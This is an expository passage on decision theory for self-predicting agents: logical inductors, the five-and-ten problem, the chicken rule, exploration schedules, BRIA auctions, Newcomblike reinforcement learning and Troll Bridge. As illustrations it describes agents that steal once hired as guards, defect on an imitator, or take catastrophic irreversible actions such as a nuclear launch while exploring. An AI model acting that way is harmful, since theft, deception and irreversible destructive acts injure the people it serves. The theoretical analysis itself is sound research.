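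A trader can build such a contract from ordinary shares. Suppose a share of "the agent takes the $10" costs 2 cents and a share of "the agent takes the $10 and keeps it" costs 1 cent, so the conditional probability of keeping it is 50%. The trader buys one share of the second statement for 1 cent and sells half a share of the first for 1 cent, so the trade costs nothing overall. If the agent takes the $5, the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the $10, the trader gains 50 cents if the agent keeps it and loses 50 cents if it doesn't.

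In a simplified market, one trader has $1,000 and the others have $60 in total. The rich trader offers contracts on the $10 at $1 each.

1. The $10 bill really pays $10, so the rich trader risks $9 on each contract. It can cover 111 contracts.
2. The other traders value the contracts correctly and spend all their money on them. They can afford only 60, so the price stays at $1.
3. The agent takes $1 as the expected payoff of the $10 bill, compares it with $5 and takes the $5.
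4. The market refunds all 60 contracts. The rich trader still has $1,000 and the others still have $60.
5. The next round starts with the same budgets, and the rich trader makes the same offer.

The rich trader prices the $5 bill correctly, so it loses nothing on the contracts that do pay out. Garrabrant argues that some logical inductors contain a trader like this, and that an agent using one of them takes the $5 forever, assuming the market learns the result of each round before the next one. If results arrive later, the trader can do the same on rounds that are far enough apart.

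None of this breaks the rule against exploitation. The other traders are right about the $10 bill, but they can't profit from a contract that the market refunds, however cheaply they bought it.

This is a worst case. In the discussion after a later talk, *What Would I Do* (2020), Garrabrant said that whether the agent gets stuck depends on the particular inductor. A commenter on the earlier post asked whether so rich a trader was representative, and suggested adding traders who would keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum. The reply was that researchers look at worst cases because the dynamics of these markets are hard to analyse precisely, and that the extra traders wouldn't help. The rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, so it isn't enough for the market to give that action a positive probability. The same objection applies to Hoang's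 condition that every decision have a probability above zero.

Another commenter pointed out an easier solution to this version of the problem. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" has a short proof, so an inductor that gives proven statements probability 1 and respects simple logical combinations would value the $10 bill correctly. The two bills stand in here for problems where the agent can't prove what its actions will lead to and has to generalise from experience.

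### Making the trader pay

With *epsilon-exploration*, the agent sometimes takes an action regardless of its estimates. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes each action with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the one with the best estimate.

If epsilon is 0.01, the agent takes the $10 after about 100 rounds on average, while the contracts still cost $1. The 60 contracts pay out, and the rich trader loses 60 × $9 = $540. It now has $460 and the others have $600. If the price in the next round were $5, the others could buy 120 contracts, but the rich trader would risk $5 on each and could cover only 92. The price therefore rises above $5, and the agent takes the $10 because it now rates that option best.

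From then on, exploration makes the agent take the $5 in one round out of a hundred. This costs it 0.01 × $5 = 5 cents a round, so it averages $9.95. The 5-cent loss is much smaller than the $5 a round the stuck agent lost, but it continues long after the agent has learned what both bills are worth.

With a smaller epsilon, the agent loses less reward to exploration, but its estimates are less reliable. *Musings on Exploration*, a critical post on the subject, notes that dividing by a small probability magnifies errors. Suppose the inductor's probability for "takes the $10 and keeps it" is off by 0.001. The conditional probability of keeping the $10 after taking it is then off by 0.1 if the agent takes it with probability 0.01, and by 0.5 if the agent takes it with probability 0.002. Exploration also teaches the agent only the results of forced actions, which can differ from the results of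 chosen ones.

### Exploration the agent can't foresee

Suppose the agent explores on every hundredth round instead of at random. The rich trader then sells its cheap contracts on the other 99 rounds, when the agent never takes the $10 and the market always refunds the contracts. The agent ends up with one $10 bill in every hundred rounds. The post *Predictable Exploration* argues more generally that exploration an inductor can easily predict doesn't improve its estimates, because the inductor already knows which action is coming.

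A deterministic program can get the effect of a coin flip by predicting itself. Garrabrant's talk starts with a program that goes left if the market gives "it goes left" a probability below one half, and otherwise goes right. If the price stayed at 60 cents, the program would always go right, and a trader could sell shares of "left" every round without ever paying out. If the price stayed at 40 cents, the program would always go left, and a trader could buy shares at 40 cents and collect $1 for each. The price therefore has to converge to 50 cents, and no trader can predict what the program will do. Replacing one half with *p* gives a program that goes left with probability *p*.

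The sequence need not look like coin flips in every respect. Garrabrant adds in a comment that the program might go left many times in a row. Its share of lefts, both overall and on any easily computed set of rounds, must come arbitrarily close to one half again and again, but it need not converge to one half.

The full agent uses this device for exploration:

```
if P(I take the $10) < epsilon, take the $10
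if P(I take the $5) < epsilon, take the $5
otherwise, take the bill with the higher conditional expectation
```

If the agent is too sure that it will take one bill, it takes the other. This is the chicken rule with a probability in place of a proof. With epsilon at 0.01, the price of "I take the $10" can't stay at half a cent, because the agent would then take the $10 every time and buyers would make 99.5 cents a share. The agent therefore takes the $10 under this rule in about one round in a hundred, until its estimate for the $10 improves.

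The chicken rule never triggers if the agent's theory is sound, but the threshold version works only because it does trigger. An audience member asked whether it was odd to give an agent accurate beliefs by adding strange behaviour that it would probably never carry out. Garrabrant replied that the agent would carry it out, with probability epsilon. He agreed that this was awful, but called exploration "the best thing we have right now" for dealing with spurious counterfactuals.

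The talk also describes an agent that asks, "Given that I won, what did I probably do?" and copies the resulting distribution, instead of comparing conditional expectations. Suppose going left always wins and going right wins half the time. If the agent expects to go left with probability *p*, then given a win, the probability that it went left is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Starting from one half, repeated copying gives 67%, 80%, 89%, approaching certainty. But an agent that starts at *p* = 0 stays there because it is sure that it won by going right, so it needs the exploration rule too.

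### Exploring less and less

An agent that explores at a fixed rate epsilon keeps losing money on exploration, so a designer would like the rate to fall towards zero. But if it falls too fast, the rich trader will lose only a few times and keep enough money to carry on.

Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/2^*n* on round *n*, starting from round 2. These probabilities add up to one half, so the expected number of explorations over the agent's entire future is one half. After round 10, the chance that it ever explores again is below one in a thousand.

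A rate of 1/*n* falls more slowly. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops exploring, but it explores only about 13 times in the first million rounds. If each exploration takes the $5, the total cost is about $67, compared with $50,000 at a fixed 1%. A trader that bets against the $10 on every round will lose infinitely often.

But a trader can bet only on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the exploration rates are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16. These rates add up to 1, so the trader loses only once on average and can keep the agent away from the $10 on all the later powers of two. Those may be the rounds that matter most. Any falling exploration rate that a program can compute quickly has this weakness, because a trader can pick rounds so sparse that their rates add up to a finite number.

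The threshold rule is weaker still against this attack, as Garrabrant explains in a comment on the talk. One trader sells the cheap contracts on the sparse rounds. A second trader buys shares of "I take the $10" on those rounds, which keeps the price just above the threshold, so the rule never triggers. The second trader's shares turn out worthless, but if the sparse rounds are the powers of two, buying one share on each costs about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, or $1 in total.

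*Density-zero exploration* closes this gap. The share of exploring rounds falls to zero, but the agent never stops exploring on any set of rounds that an efficient program can pick out. The designer gives each of these infinitely many sets *X* a positive weight *p*(*X*), and the weights add up to 1. On the *k*-th round in *X*, the set adds *p*(*X*)/*k* to the probability of exploring. The total probability of exploring on round *n* is the sum of the contributions from all sets that contain *n*.

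Suppose the set of all rounds has weight 1/2 and the set of powers of two has weight 1/4. Round 1,024 is the tenth power of two, so these two sets give it an exploration rate of about 1/2 × 1/1,024 + 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%. Round 1,025 isn't a power of two and gets only about 0.05% from them. The rate is higher on the sparse rounds where a trader could otherwise have avoided exploration.

On any set *X*, the rates add up to at least

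*p*(*X*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

The sum in brackets grows without limit, even when multiplied by a fixed positive weight, so the agent can expect to explore infinitely often on *X*.

The overall rate still goes to zero. Some finite collection of the sets has weights that add up to at least 99.9%, so the remaining sets together never contribute more than 0.1%. The contribution of each set in the collection goes to zero as *k* grows, so after some round these sets together contribute less than 0.1% and the overall rate stays below 0.2%. The same argument works for any positive bound in place of 0.2%.

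These guarantees can take an extremely long time to have any effect. With a weight of 1/4, the agent can expect its first exploration within the first 31 powers of two, or roughly the first two billion rounds. A set with a weight of one in a thousand might need about 10^434 members before the expected number of explorations from it reaches one.

The most obvious proof that a self-predicting agent keeps exploring also has a gap, since the agent's explorations aren't independent coin flips. The proof relies on a trader who could make unlimited money by selling shares of "the agent explores this round" if the agent stopped exploring. *A Difficulty with Density-Zero Exploration* observes that this can fail if the market learns only much later whether the agent explored. At an exploration rate of 1/*n*, a trader that sells one share a round for a million rounds collects about $13 but, until the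 results come in, might owe nearly $1 million. If it sells less to limit this risk, it may never earn an unlimited amount. According to an update to the post, the proof works if there is an easily computed limit on how long the results take.

### Actions that can't be undone

So far, a bad choice has affected only one round. *Musings on Exploration* lists actions that an agent shouldn't try even once: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards close to the ground and overwriting its own source code with random bits. If exploration has a 1% chance of forcing a fatal action each round, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000.

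Lowering the rate to 1/*n* doesn't save it. The chance of getting from round 2 to round *N* without taking the fatal action is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*N* − 1)/*N* = 1/*N*

which goes to zero. If the explorations are independent, what matters is whether the rates add up to a finite number. If they do, the agent has some chance of never taking the action, and if they don't, it is certain to take it eventually. This is also what decides whether a trader with a false bet loses without end.

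| Exploration rate on round *n* | Does the rate fall to zero? | Expected explorations on all rounds | Expected explorations on rounds 2, 4, 8, … | Chance of never taking a fatal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | No | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 |
| 1/*n* | Yes | Unlimited | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2^*n* | Yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 58% |
| Density-zero | Yes | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 |

Only the schedule that can leave the agent stuck on the $5 gives it a chance of avoiding the trap.

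*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a similar result for a broad class of agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment, it eventually does about as well as possible from its current position. Such an agent has to try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a state that gives near-maximal reward forever, where it could safely stop exploring.

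*Musings on Exploration* concludes that agents should explore only when they expect the information to benefit them more over their whole future than exploring harms them, as AIXI does. The agents in the market examples can't make this calculation because they score each round separately. However, a sufficiently dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from ever exploring. According to the post, evidence gathered safely elsewhere should correct most false beliefs about traps, as small nuclear tests tell us about large ones. A commenter replied that this fails for hypotheses that agree with the truth until one critical moment, because no earlier evidence can rule them out.

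Another commenter thought the danger was smaller than it looks because an agent can learn from simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one of size 10^999 facing the same choice. Some of the simpler agents would come to harm, but most wouldn't. The post's author replied that such an agent would still explore infinitely often itself.

The agent could also ask someone who knows better. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor a limited number of times. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. In general, the agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, there is an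 algorithm that asks less and less often and does almost as well as the mentor in the long run. The agent avoids the trap by relying on someone who already has sound estimates.

### Testing whatever promises more

Random trials aren't the only way to correct a low estimate. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, define an agent that takes its tests from the claims that others make about how much it could earn. In every round, this agent chooses an action and states an estimate of its reward between 0 and 1. Let the $10 bill be worth 1 and the $5 bill 0.5. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an action in each round and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

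- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep following the hypothesis's advice in some rounds. In those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent always takes the $5 and estimates its reward at 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10, which pays 1" promises more in every round, so the agent must test it. Every test pays exactly 1, as promised, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. The agent's estimate must therefore be 1 in all but finitely many rounds. By the first condition, its average reward must approach 1, so it takes the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

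The rich trader's trick doesn't work here, because the agent only has to test hypotheses that promise more than it already expects. It expects 0.5, so a hypothesis that promises 0.1 for the $10 has no influence on it.

The paper builds such an agent from an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids its promise, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bidder picks the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(*n* × *i*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time.

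Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends the $5 and promises 0.5, hypothesis 2 recommends the $10 and promises 1, and hypothesis 3 recommends burning both bills and promises 1. If hypothesis 1 wins the opening tie, it also wins the next few rounds. By round 5, hypothesis 2 has an allowance of 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.52, which beats 0.5. It pays 0.52, receives 1 and can then afford to bid 1 in every round. Hypothesis 3 has saved up 1 by about round 4,550, which lets it tie with hypothesis 2. If it wins the tie, the agent burns the bills, and hypothesis 3 pays 1 and receives nothing. It can't save up another 1 until about round 37 million.

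Oesterheld and colleagues argue that an agent should not simply try several policies and keep the one with the best average, because the tests may be biased. If an agent tries a good policy mostly in rounds where every option is poor, and a worse policy in rounds where the options are rich, the worse policy will look better. A promise made for a particular round avoids this bias because it sets a standard for that round. Random testing would also remove the bias, and artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice, but Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring it because they find it odd for a theory of choice to depend on randomisation.

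It also criticises the usual goal of randomised learners, minimising regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and what its best option would have given. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75, while the second would have given 1, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that always takes the second option gets 0.25 and has no regret, because the first would also have given 0.25. The agent that minimises regret therefore gets a third of the other agent's reward. BRIA theory avoids this by assigning no rewards to actions that the agent doesn't take.

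With the auction, the agent still needs to be unpredictable to the hypotheses it judges. The paper proves that a BRIA can't belong to the class of programs whose hypotheses it covers, unless its estimates are almost always at the maximum. If it did belong, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different action and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, which breaks the second condition. The agent therefore needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses.

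Irreversible actions remain a problem. If the agent's estimate stays below 1 and some hypothesis keeps predicting a reward of 1 for a fatal action, the second condition requires the agent to try it. Under the theory, the agent seeks only the best reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes an auction for decisions that take several steps. At each step, programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous owner, collects any reward and sells the right at the next step. A program can profit from an action that earns no immediate reward but leads to a valuable state, because the next buyer pays for the right to act from that state.

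Forced sales can still make a good plan unprofitable. Suppose a plan ends in a coin flip that pays $15 on heads and $5 on tails, so it is worth $10 on average. A second program could wait for the flip, then bid just over $10 after heads and nothing after tails. The first program would then receive about $7.50 on average, too little to keep bidding $10 for the plan. Competition among late bidders would solve this by pushing the price after heads towards $15. Letting owners refuse to sell would also protect the plan, but a program that became rich early could then hold on to the right to act. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner a small rent at every step to prevent this.

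## Why the results of forced actions can mislead

The chicken rule and exploration both assign a value to an action the agent wouldn't choose, based on cases in which something forces the agent to take it. That value is right only if the action has the same result when the agent chooses it. This holds for two ordinary bills, because a $10 bill is worth $10 however the agent came to pick it up. In other problems, the result depends on why the agent acted.

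### The odd worlds behind the chicken rule

An agent with the chicken rule proves that taking the $5 yields $5, although it never takes the $5. Fallenstein explained what such a proof means using models of Peano arithmetic, which are structures in which all the axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, and other models add infinitely large numbers after them. A statement has a proof exactly when it is true in every model, so an agent that relies on proofs in effect treats the models as possible worlds. It accepts "taking the $5 yields $5" if the universe pays $5 in every model in which the agent takes the $5.

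The agent must take the $5 in some models. If it took the $10 in every model, "the agent doesn't take the $5" would have a proof, and the exclusion check would find it. "There is a proof that the agent doesn't take the $5" means that some number encodes such a proof. No ordinary number does, but in some models one of the extra numbers fits the formal definition. In those models the exclusion check succeeds, and the agent takes the $5. In all other models, it goes on to its payoff search and takes the $10 as usual. So the agent takes the $5 only in models where the chicken rule has fired.

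This does no harm with ordinary bills, since a $5 bill pays $5 in those worlds too. Fallenstein then made the payoff depend on the rule. In a dollar version of that example, the $5 bill always pays $5. The $10 bill pays nothing if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take it, and $10 otherwise.

A program whose only instruction is "take the $10" gets $10, because Peano arithmetic proves that the program takes the bill and, being consistent, doesn't prove the opposite. The agent that tries payoffs from best to worst has a chicken rule built in. "The $5 brings $5" follows directly from the set-up, so this agent takes the $10 only if it first finds a proof that the $10 brings $10 or that it brings $5.

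1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "the $10 brings nothing", and the agent takes the $10.
2. Then Peano arithmetic also proves that the $10 brings $10, or that it brings $5.
3. The $10 can't bring two different payoffs, so Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take it.
4. By the terms of the problem, the $10 then pays nothing.
5. So if "the $10 brings nothing" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it has a proof.

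The agent can't also find a proof of a higher payoff unless Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so it takes the $5.

The chicken rule doesn't block this proof. In the plain five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof contradicted a genuine proof that taking the $10 yields $10, and the contradiction triggered the rule. Here no such genuine proof exists, because it would have to establish that there is no proof against taking the $10. In every model where the agent takes the $10, it does so because of a false proof, and the bill is worthless.

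Fallenstein asked whether this matters, since every agent loses at some problem designed against it. For example, a problem can punish an agent for doing whatever one particular program does. That program loses whichever action it takes, whereas the agent with the two bills would have doubled its money by taking the other one. That agent also has no warning, because it has proved exactly one payoff for each bill. When a payoff depends on a question that an agent's theory can't settle, the agent usually finds no proof and can at least tell that it doesn't know the payoff. The result applies only when the agent's theory matches the one in the payoff condition, so a problem for an agent with stronger axioms needs a stronger condition.

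### Actions that nobody foresaw

Exploration lets the agent learn from real trials instead of odd hypothetical worlds, but the trials are unusual too. The agent must not be able to predict them, or its estimates won't improve, and other people usually can't predict them either. Garrabrant observed that an exploring agent may take any action either because it rates the action best or because the exploration clause fired, and that one case can be more predictable than the other.

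Demski and Garrabrant give the case of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. Suppose a shift pays $200, the valuables are worth $1,000, and the interviewer tolerates a 1% chance of a random theft. An agent that explores 1% of the time gets the job. When exploration makes it steal, it takes home $1,200. Its records correctly show that stealing pays six times as well as guarding. But if it therefore makes theft its normal behaviour, the interviewer detects this and doesn't hire it.

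Garrabrant's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. At first, both cooperate. Occasionally, exploration makes the agent defect. The imitator can't predict this, so it cooperates and the agent gets 5. The agent learns that defecting gives a higher payoff and starts to defect regularly. The imitator learns to expect this and defects too, so the agent's payoff drops to 1. When exploration makes the agent cooperate again, the imitator doesn't predict that either, so it defects and the agent gets 0. To the agent, the imitator seems to have started defecting for reasons unrelated to the agent's own choices.

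The same thing can happen with the two bills. Garrabrant adds a large reward for being predicted to take the $5, where the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. Suppose the reward is $100 times the predicted probability, and that exploration makes the agent take its less usual bill 1% of the time:

| The agent's usual choice | Result of taking the $5 | Result of taking the $10 |
|---|---|---|
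| The $5 | $104 | $109 |
| The $10 | $6 | $11 |

Exploration lets the agent compare results within a row. In both rows the $10 comes out $5 ahead, so the agent settles on the $10 and usually gets $11. To compare habits, the agent would have to compare the top left cell with the bottom right, $104 against $11, and it can't see that difference from any single exploratory step.

A causal decision theorist would say the agent does nothing wrong, since the prediction is already fixed when it reaches for a bill. But the exploration rule was meant to give accurate values for actions without assuming that causal decision theory is right or wrong. It gives accurate values for actions taken as one-off surprises, which amounts to assuming the causal view.

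### Learners in environments that predict them

Ordinary reinforcement learners, which learn from reward by trial and error, have this difficulty without reasoning about themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners whose rewards depend on their policy (the probabilities with which they choose actions) as well as on the action they take. In their example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving may do better. Once thousands of these cars drive carefully and people know it, drivers cut them off, so careful driving takes longer and loses some of its safety benefit.

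Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each action, explore every action forever, and otherwise come closer and closer to always taking the action with the best estimate. They proved that if such a learner's policy settles down, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available, given how the environment responds to that policy. In the table above, always taking the $10 is ratifiable, but always taking the $5 isn't. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 a round, even though always taking one box would earn 10.

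Exploration can also preserve an underestimate of an action's value. In one of the paper's games, the agent plays with a partner who draws its actions from the same policy. If both pick *a*, each gets 2. If both pick *b*, each gets 1. If they differ, both get nothing. Suppose the agent has settled on *b* and tries *a* one time in a hundred. Its partner almost always plays *b* in those rounds, so *a* earns about 0.02 on average and *b* about 0.99. The agent therefore keeps playing *b*, although a policy of always playing *a* would double its reward. The paper lists always playing *b* among the game's ratifiable policies.

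Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, you choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death predicts your policy and waits in the city where he expects you. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't do that, so its policy can't converge. Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. With 1% exploration, the learner swung between the three moves in increasingly long cycles. They suspect it never converges, but haven't proved it.

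Exploration doesn't always lead to a bad policy. Against a rock-paper-scissors opponent who knows the policy, some of these learners find the best one, which is to mix the moves evenly. The paper also shows that without endless exploration, the policy a learner converges to only has to pass a much weaker test, which every policy of always taking the same action passes. The learner can then converge to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but also to always taking the $5 in the plain five-and-ten problem.

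Another remedy is to learn a value for each whole policy instead of each action. The learner would then compare the habit worth $104 with the habit worth $11. Bell and colleagues say this avoids the failure in principle, but it is not yet clear whether it is practical. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) use environments of this kind, which can simulate the agent and respond to what it would hypothetically do, as a test. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many of these environments, so its score measures how well it reflects on itself.

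### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, the environment responds directly to the agent's reason for acting. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing is worth 0, and being blown up is worth -10. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic counts as crossing for a dumb reason if it crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

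Demski presented the problem in a 2019 post, *Troll Bridge*, and credited the results to Sam Eisenstat. The troll makes it easier to see what is strange about the problem, but the mathematics goes back to *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which describes a universe where one action yields high utility only if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

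The agent again tries payoffs from best to worst, starting with "crossing brings 10". It can prove directly that not crossing brings 0, so it crosses only if it has proved that crossing brings 10 or 0.

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "crossing brings −10", and the agent crosses.
2. The agent crossed, so Peano arithmetic also proves that crossing brings 10 or that it brings 0.
3. These results conflict, so Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross.
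4. It therefore also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because the first half is false. The agent crosses when that statement has a proof, and Peano arithmetic can verify this from the agent's code. So it proves that the agent does cross.
5. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
6. So if "crossing brings −10" has a proof, it is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this whole argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves "crossing brings −10".

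The agent stays where it is. Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost everyone believes, so the bridge would have held.

### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

A commenter on Demski's post thought the reasoning sounds sane when put in plain words. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do, so the bridge blows up. An onlooker who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to conclude this and run. Demski reports that some defenders of proof-based agents accept the consequence that the agent's choice controls whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, and regard the problem as unfair.

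Demski accepts that staying put is a sensible choice for this agent. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. What Demski objects to is its certainty that the bridge would explode, when it should be unsure. To show that the reasoning can also lead to a bad choice, the post changes the agent to one that weighs risks. This agent works as follows:

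```
if P(cross) = 0, cross
if P(don't cross) = 0, don't cross
otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation,
  and don't cross if they are equal
```

The agent gives probability 1 to whatever its theory proves. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first line makes the agent cross. Suppose the theory proves that crossing brings −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Crossing had a lower expectation than the 0 for not crossing, so the first line must have made the agent cross. The troll then blows up the bridge, and crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves that crossing brings −10, so the agent doesn't cross.

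This argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Suppose the explosion loses the agent a millionth of a point instead of 10, and the agent is 99% sure that its logic is sound. Weighing the risk would give crossing an expected value of about 9.9, but the agent still won't cross, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion. Better starting beliefs would have prevented the cosmic-ray agent's bad valuation, which depended on how it divided a small probability. This agent will refuse to cross whatever it initially believes about its own soundness, as long as it accepts the proof.

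Demski compares the mistake to one a chess player might make. The player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting their queen in danger. They reason that only bad players endanger their queen, and that bad players would botch a four-move checkmate. They conclude that they would botch it, so they don't make the move. A commenter who disagreed with Demski replied that this reasoning can be sensible, because someone whose skill varies from day to day, and who notices that a flashy move tempts them, may expect to follow it up badly.

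Demski conceded the point for a player who has independent evidence that they make the move on bad days. But Demski maintains that the reasoning is circular if the move looks dumb only because blunders would follow it, and the blunders are likely only because the move is dumb. By this test, the proof-searching agent's refusal to cross is partly excusable, because the agent knows in advance that it takes no unproved risks, so crossing really would mean that something was wrong. The risk-weighing agent has no such excuse, since it could have crossed as a calculated gamble. Its refusal therefore seems to be a plain error and the stronger case against the chicken rule.

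One commenter suggested that the agent should decide that it is generally reasonable, cross, and stop thinking before it finds the proof. Demski answered that the proof is short, and that an agent's early thoughts are unreliable. An agent that stops before finding the proof probably hasn't thought long enough to trust its other conclusions.

The result leaves the designer in what Demski calls a catch-22. Without the chicken rule, the agent is vulnerable to the much more common spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. With it, the agent has a dumb reason to take each action it might not take, and a troll can punish it for acting on that reason.

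### The troll and agents that learn

Crossing the bridge a few times does not necessarily teach an agent that it is safe. If the agent explores, a random step onto the bridge also counts as crossing for a dumb reason, so in this version the troll blows up the bridge whenever exploration makes the agent cross. Demski adapts the Löbian argument to this case. He also states, without giving the proof, that an agent based on a logical inductor can cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the argument and never choose to cross again.

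*Passing Troll Bridge*, a 2018 post, looks at which logical inductors fail in this way. To apply Löb's theorem, the agent must treat crossing as bad whenever there is a proof that crossing is bad. This condition holds if the market moves a statement to 100% as soon as it is proved, and the agent then probably refuses to cross. The standard design seems to allow the same result because it limits a trader's bets by how much the trader might lose. Buying shares in a proved statement can't lose money, so a small trader can buy an enormous number of them and outweigh everyone else.

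This also weakens the story of the rich trader who keeps an agent away from the $10. If a proof that taking the $10 yields $10 arrives in time, a trader with very little money can overpower the rich one. The post concludes that the argument that an agent can get stuck taking the $5 fails for the standard design when such proofs are available, and suggests that the agent's choice may depend on the order in which proofs arrive.

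The post then caps how many shares any trader can move at once and gives most of the money to a trader who bets that crossing is safe. If a proof that crossing is bad appeared, this trader could keep betting against it and the agent would cross anyway. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so the Löbian argument fails and the agent keeps crossing, except when exploration interferes. Part of the argument depends on an unproved conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls. The agent succeeds only because the designer gave most of the money to a trader with the right belief. The post calls the fix "horribly hacky" and predicts that the true solution will drop exploration steps altogether.

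*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is unfair to exploring agents, though it also argues for eliminating exploration for other reasons. Nearly every method of balancing new trials against known rewards experiments at recognisable moments, and a troll can punish the agent at those moments. A person who crossed bridges only when they felt like trying something unusual, and got blown up each time, would also learn to avoid them. Experiments are how anyone learns what causes what, so it is unreasonable to demand good results in an environment that punishes experimenting.

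This is a fair defence of a simple reinforcement learner, and Demski largely agrees with it. Such a learner can cross safely if it starts out optimistic, because it then crosses by choice and the troll leaves it alone. A learner that stays away after repeated explosions is responding sensibly to what it saw. The defence doesn't cover an agent that reasons logically, because that agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, even after many safe crossings in a row.

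### Exploring in the open

If surprise is the problem, the agent might explore in a way that others can foresee, an option that *Predictable Exploration* considers. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that announces it will take one box this round learns what a reliable one-boxer gets. But the agent's own market also predicts the exploration, so its estimates don't improve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates invites the other player to defect, and so learns that cooperating is a bad idea.

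The post suggests exploring over policies to deal with the Prisoner's Dilemma. One policy, NicerBot, estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate and cooperates with a slightly higher probability. With the payoffs used above and a margin of one percentage point, a player who always defects against NicerBot gets about 1.04, and one who always cooperates gets 3. A player who can see that the agent is trying out NicerBot this round therefore has a reason to cooperate, and the agent learns that NicerBot works well.

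The post describes weaknesses in this plan. Agents that learn from unpredictable exploration would defect even against NicerBot. A clever opponent might also hold out for better terms by cooperating only when the agent tries a policy even more generous than NicerBot. The opponent would then control what the agent learns.

The agent could keep its own estimates sound by deciding with an earlier state of its market, one that has run for less time. The earlier market can't predict the exploration, but other players who have computed for longer can. The earlier market picks a policy, which then responds to the beliefs of the later, better-informed market. Choosing how early a state to use is difficult, because a very early market gives poor estimates and a late one can already predict what the agent will do.

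*An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018) turns this difficulty into a test problem. The agent receives accurate prior beliefs about how agents like it behave, and an observation that can reveal whether it is about to explore. If it ignores the observation, every action has a positive probability and it can condition on each one, but it loses useful information about the world. If it uses the observation, it may learn that it isn't exploring. The actions it won't take then have probability zero, and conditioning on them gives 0/0 again.

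### Doing without forced actions

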